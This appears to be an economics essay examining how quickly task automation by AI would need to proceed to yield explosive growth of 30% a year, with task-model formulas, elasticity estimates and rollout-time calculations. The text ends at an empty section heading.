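# How fast gradual automation must proceed to produce explosive economic growth

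## The case for explosive growth and where time enters it

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means growth in world output at roughly ten times today's pace, usually defined as at least 30% a year. Davidson (2021) used this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, defined it more strictly, requiring inflation-adjusted world output in a year to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by at least 30%. Measuring from the previous peak avoids counting recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. Output here means the figure that statistical agencies publish, so changes that people feel but the national accounts don't record are excluded.

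At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. At 3%, it doubles about every 23 years and grows by roughly a third in a decade. World growth is now close to 3%: ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives 3.5% for 2025 and an International Monetary Fund forecast of 3.1% for 2026. Even China, catching up with technology that richer countries had already developed, averaged only 9.5% between 1979 and 2018. But growth has accelerated tenfold before. In the estimates Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The older figures are highly uncertain, but growth was clearly once far slower.

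The case for another acceleration starts from labour. Investors can turn output into more machines and buildings, but today they cannot turn it into more workers. Davidson argues that before about 1880 more output did, more or less, lead to more workers. It fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. Machines that could do people's work would restore the loop, because investors can turn output into more machines.

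### Tasks, bottlenecks and σ

Economists often study automation with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks and either people or machines do each one. The model's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, growing food and cooking it, with one worker on each, and σ is 1/2. Output is then 1 / (1/g + 1/c), where g is the amount of growing and c the amount of cooking. With one unit of each, output is 0.5. Now machines take over the growing. Output rises to 0.91 with ten units of growing and 0.99 with a hundred, but even unlimited growing can only raise it to 1, because there is still only one cook. Cooking has become a bottleneck, a task that people still do and that limits total output however much the machines produce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such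 tasks "weak links" and give the general result that if every task but one is infinite, output equals the amount of the scarce one.

Output can rise further because the farmer no longer needs to farm and can cook instead. With two cooks instead of one, output rises to 2, four times its starting level. It then stays there until the cooks get better at cooking or someone automates cooking too.

When σ is above 1, the cap disappears. At σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in growing alone multiplies output about thirtyfold, and further increases keep raising output, as though people were willing to eat more raw food when cooks are scarce. The same method works for many tasks. Output is the sum of each task's amount raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, with that sum then raised to the power σ/(σ−1). For any σ below 1, the first exponent is negative, so an abundant task contributes almost nothing to the sum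 and the scarce ones dominate it.

In most models in this debate, including Jones and Tonetti's, σ is assumed to be below 1. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because economists usually measure how well capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti point out that this measure differs from σ once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

Bottlenecks may also explain why a century of automation has not already raised growth. Farming once made up a very large share of the economy, so its productivity strongly affected total output. As machines made food plentiful in rich countries, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and further progress in farming came to matter little for total output. On Davidson's account, growth came to depend on the work that machines had not yet taken over.

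The fourfold rise in the food economy is a level effect, meaning output rises once and then stays at its new level. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, so output keeps pulling away from where it would have been. The two can look identical in a single year's statistics. If the fourfold rise takes five years, output grows by about 32% a year, which is explosive growth while it lasts. If it takes twenty years, output grows by about 7% a year.

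### Three arguments for 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for explosive growth, all based on the idea that AI could substitute for labour and that investment could multiply the supply of AI.

One concerns increasing returns to scale. Ideas are unusual among economic inputs because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Duplicating every factory and worker should therefore double output without any new ideas, and new ideas would raise it further. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where A is productivity, K is the stock of everything that investment can buy, including artificial workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. They adopt an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that each 1% increase in research effort is associated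 with only about 0.32% more productivity.

Both K and research effort now grow with output, so whether growth accelerates depends on the sum β + 0.32. If the sum exceeds 1, as it does for any β above 0.68, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, the extra output funds a still larger round of investment, and the growth rate keeps rising. If exact copying doubles output, β is 1, and doubling all inputs yields about two and a half times the output. Scarce land or energy could lower β, and Erdil and Besiroglu grant that institutions may matter more for growth than this kind of model allows, but they still regard the argument as relatively strong.

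The digital-workers argument doesn't rely on new ideas. It holds technology fixed and assumes that doubling labour and capital exactly doubles output, and that investors can buy artificial workers at c dollars each. Growth then exceeds 30% a year whenever c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output invested. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on hardware costs at the time and one prominent estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an investment rate of 20% is enough, and many countries have reached that rate.

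The result is sensitive to its assumptions. At 10^16 operations a second, a high but possible figure in the same estimate, c is $150,000 and no feasible investment rate is high enough. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. However, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices about every two and a half years, which would offset the factor of ten in a little over eight years. The argument therefore gets stronger the longer capable AI takes to arrive, if the price trend lasts.

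The remaining argument is for a one-time gain compressed into a short period. As in the food economy, but on a world scale, machines supply most tasks almost without limit, people move into the rest, and output jumps to a new level. That level is a hundred times higher if people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 1/2. The argument does not rely on accelerating research or full automation, so Erdil and Besiroglu present it as a worst-case argument that might hold if their others fail.

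They also think it is less robust than the others. "Almost without limit" is a generous assumption, since they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Nobody has good information about what share of tasks would stay with people. The rise in output could also be spread over so many years that growth comes nowhere near 30% in any of them. They have no decisive answer to this last point and concede that long delays are possible.

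### What full automation implies in standard models

The increasing-returns and digital-workers arguments describe an economy in which machines can already replace workers nearly everywhere. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews what standard growth models imply for such an economy. In the simplest version, output is A × K + B × L, where K is the number of machines, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, L is a fixed number of workers and B is their productivity. If A is constant, machines build more machines and output grows exponentially. This growth is fast unless A is very low or people reinvest very little. If engineers keep raising A, the growth rate rises too. In both cases, workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

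Fixed natural resources weaken this result but don't overturn it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which resources earn 5% of income and machines can earn the other 95%. Long-run growth is then twenty times the rate of productivity growth, compared with about one and a half times when capital earns a third of income, as it does now. With the higher multiple, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would support output growth of about 30% a year.

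Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate, and production still needs people, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Trammell and Korinek expect a temporary burst of faster progress, which could bring forward the automation of everything else. They note that research on chips and software has had much higher returns than research in general, so they do not rule out an explosion that starts there. But the robust result in their review is the one for production, and they do not estimate how likely it is. In their 2025 revision, they did not see an explosion beginning, since growth was not rising and capital still complemented labour more than it replaced it.

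*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the usual condition that explosive growth requires full automation, since fast progress on some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag behind. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", and that this requirement delays the large gains.

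Trammell and Korinek describe an exception, taken from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Normally there are enough machines to cover every task they can do, so it would be wasteful to assign people to those tasks. But if tasks become automatable faster than machines are built, there are too few machines to cover them. People then work alongside machines on the same tasks, and one more machine is worth exactly as much as some number of extra workers. If the shortage persists, growth proceeds as it would under full automation, even though some tasks still require people. This requires fast automation, because machine-building can keep up with a slow rollout.

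Partial automation can also produce a temporary boom. Davidson gives the example of an economy in which care work is the only work people still do. Everything else can expand very fast while care is a small part of the economy, but care eventually absorbs most spending and holds growth down. How high growth gets before then depends partly on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

### The slow-rollout objection

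Call the years between automation's first large economic effect and its completion the rollout time, T. The objection that a long T prevents explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu set out in order to answer it, has two premises and two steps:

1. Tasks differ widely in how hard they are to automate. The hardest need many orders of magnitude more computation or data than the easiest.
2. Computation and data accumulate gradually.
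3. Machines therefore take over the easy tasks long before the hard ones, and the gain in output spreads over the whole interval.
4. A gain that spreads over a long enough interval need never raise output by 30% in any one year.

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a ten-thousandfold increase in world output, spread evenly over 80 years. Growth of about 12% a year would be the fastest sustained growth in the history of the world economy, but it would not be explosive. They suggest physical work as the likeliest source of such a delay, since general-purpose robots may need far more data and research than software that handles text. Regulation could also stretch out the gain, for reasons unrelated to how hard the tasks are.

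If the premises hold and the gain does arrive evenly, the objection defeats the argument from a one-time gain, which relies only on a large increase over a short period. It does less damage to the arguments from increasing returns and digital workers. Machines that can build machines or do research will do so whether the last human task is automated after ten years or eighty. A slow rollout delays the resulting compounding without removing the mechanism behind it, though a long enough delay may amount to a refutation for anyone asking about this century.

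Growth during a slow rollout could also use up the physical room for later explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could expand about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. They say these limits still permit explosive growth with no improvement in efficiency if the transition takes 20 years or less. The 20-year figure is slightly generous, because a hundredfold rise at a steady 30% a year takes between 17 and 18 years. But assuming no improvement in efficiency is pessimistic for a rollout that lasts many decades.

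Step 3 requires tasks to vary widely in difficulty. If the hardest tasks took only ten times as much computation as the easiest, even gradual accumulation would cover that range in a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the real range is wide enough to cause an 80-year delay. Step 4 uses "need never" rather than "will never" because an average below 30% still allows single years above 30% if the gain is concentrated in them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect it to be concentrated at the end, when the last bottlenecks are removed.

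For these reasons they judge it unlikely that slow automation will block explosive growth, though they find the objection more compelling than most others they examine. Epoch AI, the research group where both were based, published a plain-language summary of the same work, *Explosive Growth from AI*. It lists the possibility that automation takes "a century or more" among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, and puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

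## How rollout time sets the average growth rate

The argument from a one-time gain depends on how much output rises in total and how many years the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the total rise, which determines the longest a rollout can take if growth is to average 30% a year. The figures that follow are original calculations unless the text credits a source.

### The size of the one-time gain

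Erdil and Besiroglu start with an economy that spreads its workers and machines evenly over many equally important tasks. AI then makes most tasks nearly free, while people keep a share f of them. With σ below 1, tasks in unlimited supply add nothing to the task model's sum, so only the human tasks still count. Each of these gets 1/f times as much work as before, because everyone has moved to them. The sum falls from 1 to f × (1/f)^((σ−1)/σ), which simplifies to f^(1/σ). Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the total gain, M:

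M = f^(−1/(1−σ))

If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 1/2, M is 0.1^(−2), or 100. In the food economy, f and σ were both 1/2, and output rose fourfold. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for the boost to labour productivity when people concentrate on fewer tasks.

Much of this gain comes from people changing jobs. If nobody could switch, output would rise only by f^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is tenfold rather than a hundredfold in the same example. Switching takes time, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician. In the paper's most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. The remaining tenfold gain could therefore come years after the work is automated.

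The gain is very sensitive to both f and σ:

| Share of tasks people keep (f) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.45 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold | 207-fold |
| 25% | 7-fold | 12-fold | 16-fold | 102-fold | 43,000-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold | 66-fold | 100-fold | 2,150-fold | 49 million-fold |
| 5% | 72-fold | 232-fold | 400-fold | 21,700-fold | 10 billion-fold |

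Erdil and Besiroglu take their plausible range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. With f at 10%, the gain could be anywhere from 66-fold to 49 million-fold across that range.

It may also be too high. The estimates are for capital and labour as a whole, and Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper bound on σ, since moving tasks to machines gives firms extra flexibility. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), a larger survey, also found lower values. Its 3,186 estimates from 121 studies averaged 0.9. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of large and statistically significant results to reach print more often, cut the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the better methods cut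 it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.6.

Erdil and Besiroglu say that σ would have to be below about a third to rule out massive increases in output, and they regard such values as outside the standard range. The evidence from Gechert and colleagues makes 0.3 the best single guess, and Jones and Tonetti adopt it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. So the 100-fold example is still defensible, but 27-fold is at least as reasonable a central case when people keep a tenth of the tasks.

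### From a total gain to a yearly rate

A gain of M over T years means average growth of M^(1/T) − 1 a year. Setting this equal to 30% and solving for T gives the longest rollout that still averages 30%:

T = ln M / ln 1.3

For growth to average at least 30% a year, the rollout can take at most about 9 years for a 10-fold gain in output, 18 for 100-fold, 26 for 1,000-fold and 35 for 10,000-fold. Each further tenfold increase in the gain allows only about nine more years, so a rollout that takes twice as long needs the square of the original gain to keep the same average.

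Any rollout within this limit must include at least one year of explosive growth, however unevenly the gain arrives, because growth cannot be below its average in every year. A longer rollout includes such a year only if enough of the gain is concentrated in a short period.

Growth from other sources allows a slightly slower rollout. If output would have grown by 3% a year anyway, the limit for a 100-fold gain rises from 18 years to about 20, and the limit for a 10,000-fold gain rises from 35 to about 40. But some of today's 3% already comes from automation, so adding all of it counts some of the gain twice.

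The table gives average growth without this extra 3%:

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 80 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-fold | 39% | 12% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 17% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 10,000-fold | 151% | 36% | 12% | 9.6% |

Over a decade, all three gains easily produce explosive growth. Over 30 years only the largest does, and over a century none comes close, because averaging 30% for a hundred years would require output to rise about 250 billion-fold. Epoch AI's plain-language summary describes rapid automation as taking "less than ten years". A tenfold gain would have to happen roughly that fast to average 30%, but a hundredfold gain could take longer. Erdil and Besiroglu think the rollout could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Averaging 30% would then require a gain of about 2,600-fold over 30 years or 36,000-fold over 40.

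In the example of a 10,000-fold gain over 80 years, growth averages 12% a year. That is not explosive, but it is about four times today's rate and would double the world economy every six years, or about 13 times during the rollout. If the gain were 100-fold instead, growth would average 5.9% a year, about twice today's rate. So even where the slow-rollout objection succeeds, it doesn't imply that growth stays normal.

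A 10,000-fold gain is also a lot to assume. It requires that people keep no more than 1% of tasks if σ is 1/2, or about 0.16% if σ is 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu instead get gains of this order by assuming that σ is about 0.7 and that people insist on human providers for 5% to 10% of tasks, much as chess fans still watch human players although computers play better. These assumptions give a gain of between 2,150-fold and 21,700-fold, and the longest rollout that averages 30% growth a year is then between 29 and 38 years.

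They add that world output has probably risen by a similar factor, 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, since the Industrial Revolution. This looks too high, because even a 1,000-fold rise over 250 years needs average growth of 2.8% a year, and in the historical estimates Davidson uses, world growth only reached 3% shortly after 1900. But the comparison is useful even if the true figure is a few hundredfold, because it shows that output has already risen enormously, largely through new technology, over so long a period that growth was not explosive in any year.

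### Land and energy

The formula for M puts no upper limit on output as f shrinks, but the planet's land and energy might. Land is the tighter of these two limits in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, with room for roughly a hundredfold expansion.

If output needs land in fixed proportion, M can't exceed about 100, whatever f and σ are. At 30% growth a year, this cap also limits the rollout time, to about 20 years by the paper's estimate. A hundredfold expansion of land use can sustain that growth for 20 years only if output per square kilometre also rises by a little over 3% a year. In the paper's unrounded figures, 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. That allows a 67-fold expansion, which lasts 16 years at 30% a year.

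Ordinary growth during a slow rollout would use up much of this room. Eighty years of 3% annual growth would multiply output nearly elevenfold, leaving room for only a further ninefold expansion, which would take eight to nine years at 30%.

However, taller buildings raise output per square kilometre, and software needs very little land. Epoch AI argues that people can use resources much more efficiently, especially when doing so would allow a large acceleration in growth. For the 80-year example to fit on the available land, output per square kilometre would have to rise by about 6% a year. Explosive growth would require much faster improvement, because achieving the same gain in 35 years, the longest rollout at which growth averages 30%, would take about 14% a year.

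Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to roughly estimate the chance that a new constraint will block explosive growth. After the start of the agricultural era, growth accelerated about thirtyfold before slow population growth began to constrain it. If new constraints appear about once per thirtyfold acceleration, there is a 40% chance that another appears before growth accelerates another tenfold. They think the true chance that such a constraint blocks explosive growth is substantially lower, partly because known limits on land and energy are still far off.

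### When automated tasks are not free

The formula overstates the gain because it assumes unlimited output from automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the work people already do, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The next table shows the gain when people keep a tenth of the tasks and machines multiply the amount done of each remaining task by a finite factor.

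| Increase in each automated task | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 100-fold | 26-fold | 53-fold | 70-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 27-fold | 92-fold | 325-fold |
| Unlimited | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,150-fold |

When bottlenecks are severe, a hundredfold increase in machine output raises total output about as much as an unlimited one, because the tasks humans still do limit the total. When σ is 0.7, most of the 2,150-fold gain depends on machines being extraordinarily abundant. The assumption of unlimited machine output therefore matters most at high values of σ, where the one-time gain looks largest. If machine output rises a hundredfold, the longest rollout that averages 30% annual growth is between 12 and 16 years across all three values of σ, compared with 13 to 29 years if machine output is unlimited.

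The world's hardware in 2023 could not have supported even a tenfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Supplying nine times the work of that labour force alone would have taken about 15 times as much hardware. They expect more and better chips to remove this limit eventually, but a fast rollout leaves less time to build them. For a hundredfold increase in 15 years, machine output has to grow by 36% a year.

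Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent because its growth peaked at about 15% a year. They think twice that rate is feasible because AI could help build the factories and machines. This is a reasonable argument for 30%, though China was copying equipment that already existed elsewhere.

Automating a task also doesn't make it cheap right away. Jones and Tonetti point out that, when automation proceeds smoothly, firms hand a task to machines as soon as machines become as cheap as people. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to output, and the gain comes later as the machines keep improving. The T in the growth formula has to include those later years.

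Scenarios for the near future assume much smaller savings. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, by the start of 2030 AI does 12% of the economy's work, measured by share of pay, and cuts the cost of that work by about 36%. US output ends up 8.3% higher than without AI. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, half the explosive threshold. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The scenarios leave out robotics and stop in 2030, so they don't describe a completed rollout.

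The share of tasks that people keep, f, is the hardest part of the calculation to pin down. Erdil and Besiroglu say nothing in their one-time-gain argument requires f to be below 25%. People might have to supervise AI systems they can't fully trust, or the law might require a human in courtrooms and hospitals. With f at 25% and σ at 1/3, output rises eightfold. They round this up to about tenfold and say the gain would be explosive if it took less than a decade. But an eightfold gain over ten years averages only 23% a year, and it has to arrive in under eight years to average 30%.

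In an illustrative calculation by Jones, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. With f = 50%, the formula gives a fourfold gain if σ = 1/2, but 19% if σ = 0.2 and nobody changes jobs. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Over 20 years, a 19% gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and it would fall short of 30% even if it all arrived in one year.

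## When the same number of tasks is automated each year

Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest reply to the slow-rollout objection is that the final years of a rollout may still be explosive even when it is too long for growth to average 30% a year. With σ below 1, the last tasks that machines take over are worth far more than the first. If machines take over the same number of tasks each year until none is left, growth therefore starts slowly and becomes extremely fast in the final years. They think this would happen even if the rollout took much longer than 40 years.

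They illustrate this with a hundredfold total gain and values of σ including 1/6 and 2/3. Growth comes later when σ is lower. The figures below are original calculations from a toy model of the same kind, except where a source is cited.

### Why the last tasks are worth the most

In the food economy, where σ is 1/2, suppose automating a task makes it a hundred times as productive. Automating growing raises output 3.3-fold, and the shortage of cooks prevents any further rise. Automating cooking as well then raises output another thirtyfold. Because the two tasks are equally important, the gains would be the same in the reverse order. Whichever task is automated second brings the larger gain because automating it removes the last bottleneck.

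The same calculation works for many tasks. Suppose the economy has a fixed amount of effort, meaning workers and their equipment, which can move freely between equally important tasks. One unit of effort completes one unit of a human task or M units of an automated one, so an automated task costs 1/M as much. Let C be the lowest possible cost of a unit of output. In a task model, C^(1−σ) is the average, across all tasks, of each task's cost raised to the power 1−σ. If machines do a share a of the tasks, this average is (1 − a) + a × M^(−(1−σ)). Output is total effort divided by C. Setting total effort to 1 and writing k for 1/(1−σ) gives:

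Output = [1 − a(1 − M^(−1/k))]^(−k)

Here M is the productivity of a single automated task, which equals the total gain only if every task is automated. If M is unlimited, the formula becomes (1 − a)^(−k), which is the earlier formula for the one-time gain with f = 1 − a.

For M = 100 and σ = 1/2, output is 1/(1 − 0.9a)². Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 21%. Output is 3.3 times its starting level when half the tasks are automated, and 28 times when nine-tenths are. Automating the last tenth raises output by 261%, to 100 times its starting level.

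As automation makes some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that people still do. When machines do nine-tenths of the tasks, the remaining tenth absorbs 53% of all spending. National accounts weight each product by what people spend on it, so the final burst of growth should be visible in the statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if prices reflect what buyers would pay for one more unit, measured growth in a model of this kind equals growth in the formula's output.

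### How growth changes over the rollout

On an even-pace path, a rises by 1/T each year. With M = 100 and σ = 1/2, growth looks like this:

| Rollout time (T) | Growth in first year | Growth in last year | Years at 30% or more | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21% | 261% | 7 | 58% |
| 30 years | 6% | 69% | 4 | 17% |
| 50 years | 4% | 39% | 2 | 9.6% |
| 100 years | 2% | 19% | 0 | 4.7% |

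Growth averages well under 30% in both the 30- and 50-year rollouts but becomes explosive by the end of each. In the 50-year case, it stays below 10% for the first 35 years, so several decades of moderate growth would not rule out explosive growth later.

Growth does not reach 30% in any year of the century-long rollout. This rollout follows Erdil and Besiroglu's own example of an even pace, which is to automate 1% of the tasks that people could do in 2020 each year for a century. With that pace, a hundredfold gain and σ at 1/2, the toy model fairly easily produces a scenario without explosive growth, although Erdil and Besiroglu say such a scenario is hard to construct if full automation is possible. Growth of 19% would still be faster than any large economy has sustained, but it is well below the 30% threshold.

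The reply is much stronger against the objection's original example, in which a 10,000-fold gain is spread evenly over 80 years, or about 12% a year. If the same number of tasks is automated each year instead, growth at σ = 1/2 starts at 2.5%, ends at about 400% and exceeds 30% in each of the last seven years.

To keep growth at 12% throughout, machines would have to take over nearly 6% of tasks in the first year and only 0.06% in the last, with 91% automated by the halfway point. The objection therefore holds only if automation slows dramatically as well as taking a long time. Automation might well slow that much if the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, but a long rollout alone doesn't show that it would.

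### The longest rollout that ends explosively

In the last year of an even-pace path, output is multiplied by [1 + (M^(1/k) − 1)/T]^k. Setting this equal to 1.3 and solving for T gives the longest rollout whose final year still reaches 30%:

T = (M^(1/k) − 1) / (1.3^(1/k) − 1)

| σ | 10-fold total gain | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 13 years | 40 years | 98 years |
| 1/2 | 15 years | 64 years | 218 years |
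| 0.3 | 20 years | 120 years | 620 years |
| 1/6 | 24 years | 186 years | 1,290 years |

For a hundredfold gain, automating the same number of tasks each year more than doubles the 18-year limit for average growth at σ = 2/3 and multiplies it by ten at σ = 1/6. As σ approaches 1, the limit returns to 18 years because growth is then spread evenly over the period. An extra 3% a year of growth from other sources would raise the 64-year limit slightly, to about 73 years.

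With stronger bottlenecks, a longer rollout can still produce explosive growth because more of the gain is delayed. At σ = 1/6, even a few tasks still done by humans keep output low, so most of the hundredfold rise comes only after those tasks are automated. But the burst of growth is shorter. In a 50-year rollout, the final doubling of output takes 3.6 years at σ = 2/3 and less than one year at σ = 1/6. In a 20-year rollout, growth exceeds 30% for six years at σ = 2/3 and for four at σ = 1/6.

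These comparisons are between economies with the same total gain. They do not mean that strong bottlenecks are good for growth, since strong bottlenecks also make output smaller at every point before the end.

The limits also assume that workers can change jobs freely. If nobody could switch, human tasks would hold output back even more, and at σ = 1/2 the century-long rollout would end with growth of 99% instead of 19%. Free movement is the more natural assumption over a century, when generations of workers retire and new ones choose different jobs, but it fits a ten-year rollout less well.

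### If some tasks stay human

The final burst of growth happens only if the last tasks are also automated. If the 50-year rollout stops after 47.5 years, with 5% of tasks still done by people, output reaches 48 times its starting level at that point instead of heading for 100 times. At σ = 1/2, growth peaks at about 26% in the final twelve months and never becomes explosive.

The loss is greatest where the reply looked strongest:

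| σ | Peak growth if machines take over everything | Peak growth if 5% of tasks stay human |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 23% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 33% |
| 1/6 | 117% | 34% |

At σ = 1/2, the 50-year rollout can leave about 3% of tasks to people and still reach 30% growth, while a 30-year rollout can leave almost 13%. If each automated task becomes a thousand times as productive instead of a hundred, growth peaks at 54% even when the 50-year rollout stops at 95% of tasks. So full automation is not necessary, but a slow rollout with a hundredfold gain has to come very close to it.

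Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines never take over 5% of tasks. They think people will probably keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. In their example, output rises considerably, and its growth then settles at the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can take over every task within a finite time, growth in their model explodes, but only once the last bottlenecks are gone.

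This literature mostly assumes an answer to whether some tasks can never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes two conditions under which people could keep essential physical work. If the supply of computation eventually stops growing, a large but finite cost of automation may be enough. If computation grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be infinitely costly to automate. The second condition is very hard to meet, since human bodies already do this work with modest amounts of energy. The first is easier to believe, especially when automation has to be finished by a set date.

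*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result with a model in which machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it. When σ is at or below 1, the automated share of tasks rises continually and approaches 100%, regardless of how much data the economy starts with or how widely tasks differ in how much they benefit from data. This result depends on a condition on the model's technology and describes only the long-run limit. An economy can approach full automation without ever reaching it, so the result doesn't guarantee that the same number of tasks can be automated each year until none are left.

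Others think growth could become explosive well before machines take over the last tasks. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* relies on a temporary boom like the one in Davidson's care-work example. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, because better technology speeds up further research and higher output funds more of it. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but a slow rollout doesn't meet that condition.

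Epoch AI's growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), seems at first to contradict the back-loading reply. It combines a model of how computation improves AI with a model of investment and growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do roughly 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so much so early.

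Speed can explain most of the difference. With GATE's default σ of about 0.6 and a hundredfold gain, a 15-year even-pace rollout in the toy model gives 20% growth when 30% of tasks are automated and 31% at 60%, close to GATE's figures. A 50-year rollout gives only about 6% growth at the 30% mark. GATE's default simulation is very fast, with growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In that simulation, the optimal AI investment in 2025 alone is $25 trillion. GATE's results are therefore evidence that a fast rollout can produce explosive growth before it is complete, but they provide little evidence about a slow one.

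Potlogea and Ho also ran GATE with three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and workers can't change jobs. Growth was then also back-loaded, reaching 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks and becoming explosive only around full automation.

### If the pace slows towards the end

The toy model's final burst depends more on how many tasks machines take over in the last year than on how long the rollout lasts. For a hundredfold gain at σ = 1/2, machines must take over at least 1.6% of all the original tasks in that year. A long rollout that speeds up can therefore meet this condition even when a shorter one that slows down does not.

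Suppose machines take over 2% of tasks a year until they do 90%, and then 1% a year because the remaining tasks are harder. Full automation then takes 55 years instead of 50, and growth peaks at about 20%, roughly half the peak it would reach if the pace stayed at 2%. Even a small delay at the end matters because most of the gain comes then.

US data give some reason to expect automation to slow. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for private business, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The automated share rose by an average of 0.88 percentage points a year from 1950 to 1975, but by only 0.39 points a year after 2000. At the latest pace, automating the remaining 19% would take about another 49 years, and it would take longer if the pace keeps falling. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from asking a language model to classify tasks. They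 look more like a fixed-share path, on which each year's automation is a constant share of the remaining tasks, than an even-pace path.

Companies may also keep up the pace of automation by aiming their research at the bottlenecks, which *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues they would have intense incentives to do. It makes this point as an objection to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which treats new ideas as improving machines across all tasks at once. In *Data-Driven Automation*, investment similarly flows disproportionately to tasks where data is scarce.

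The toy model shows roughly how strong the incentive could be. At σ = 1/2, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 1.8%. Automating the last 1% raises it by 19%, in an economy that is already 84 times larger. Measured in goods, automating the last 1% is therefore worth nearly 900 times as much as automating the first, so it is the better investment even if it costs a few hundred times as much.

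This makes a moderate slowdown less likely but doesn't rule it out. The slow-rollout objection assumes that the hardest tasks need many orders of magnitude more computation or data, and a 900-fold reward would pay for only about three orders of magnitude more. Some steps, such as collecting data from robots or testing a medical device, also take time no matter how much a company is willing to pay. And the company that automates a bottleneck may capture only a small part of what the economy gains.

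### If machines are scarce when the last tasks fall

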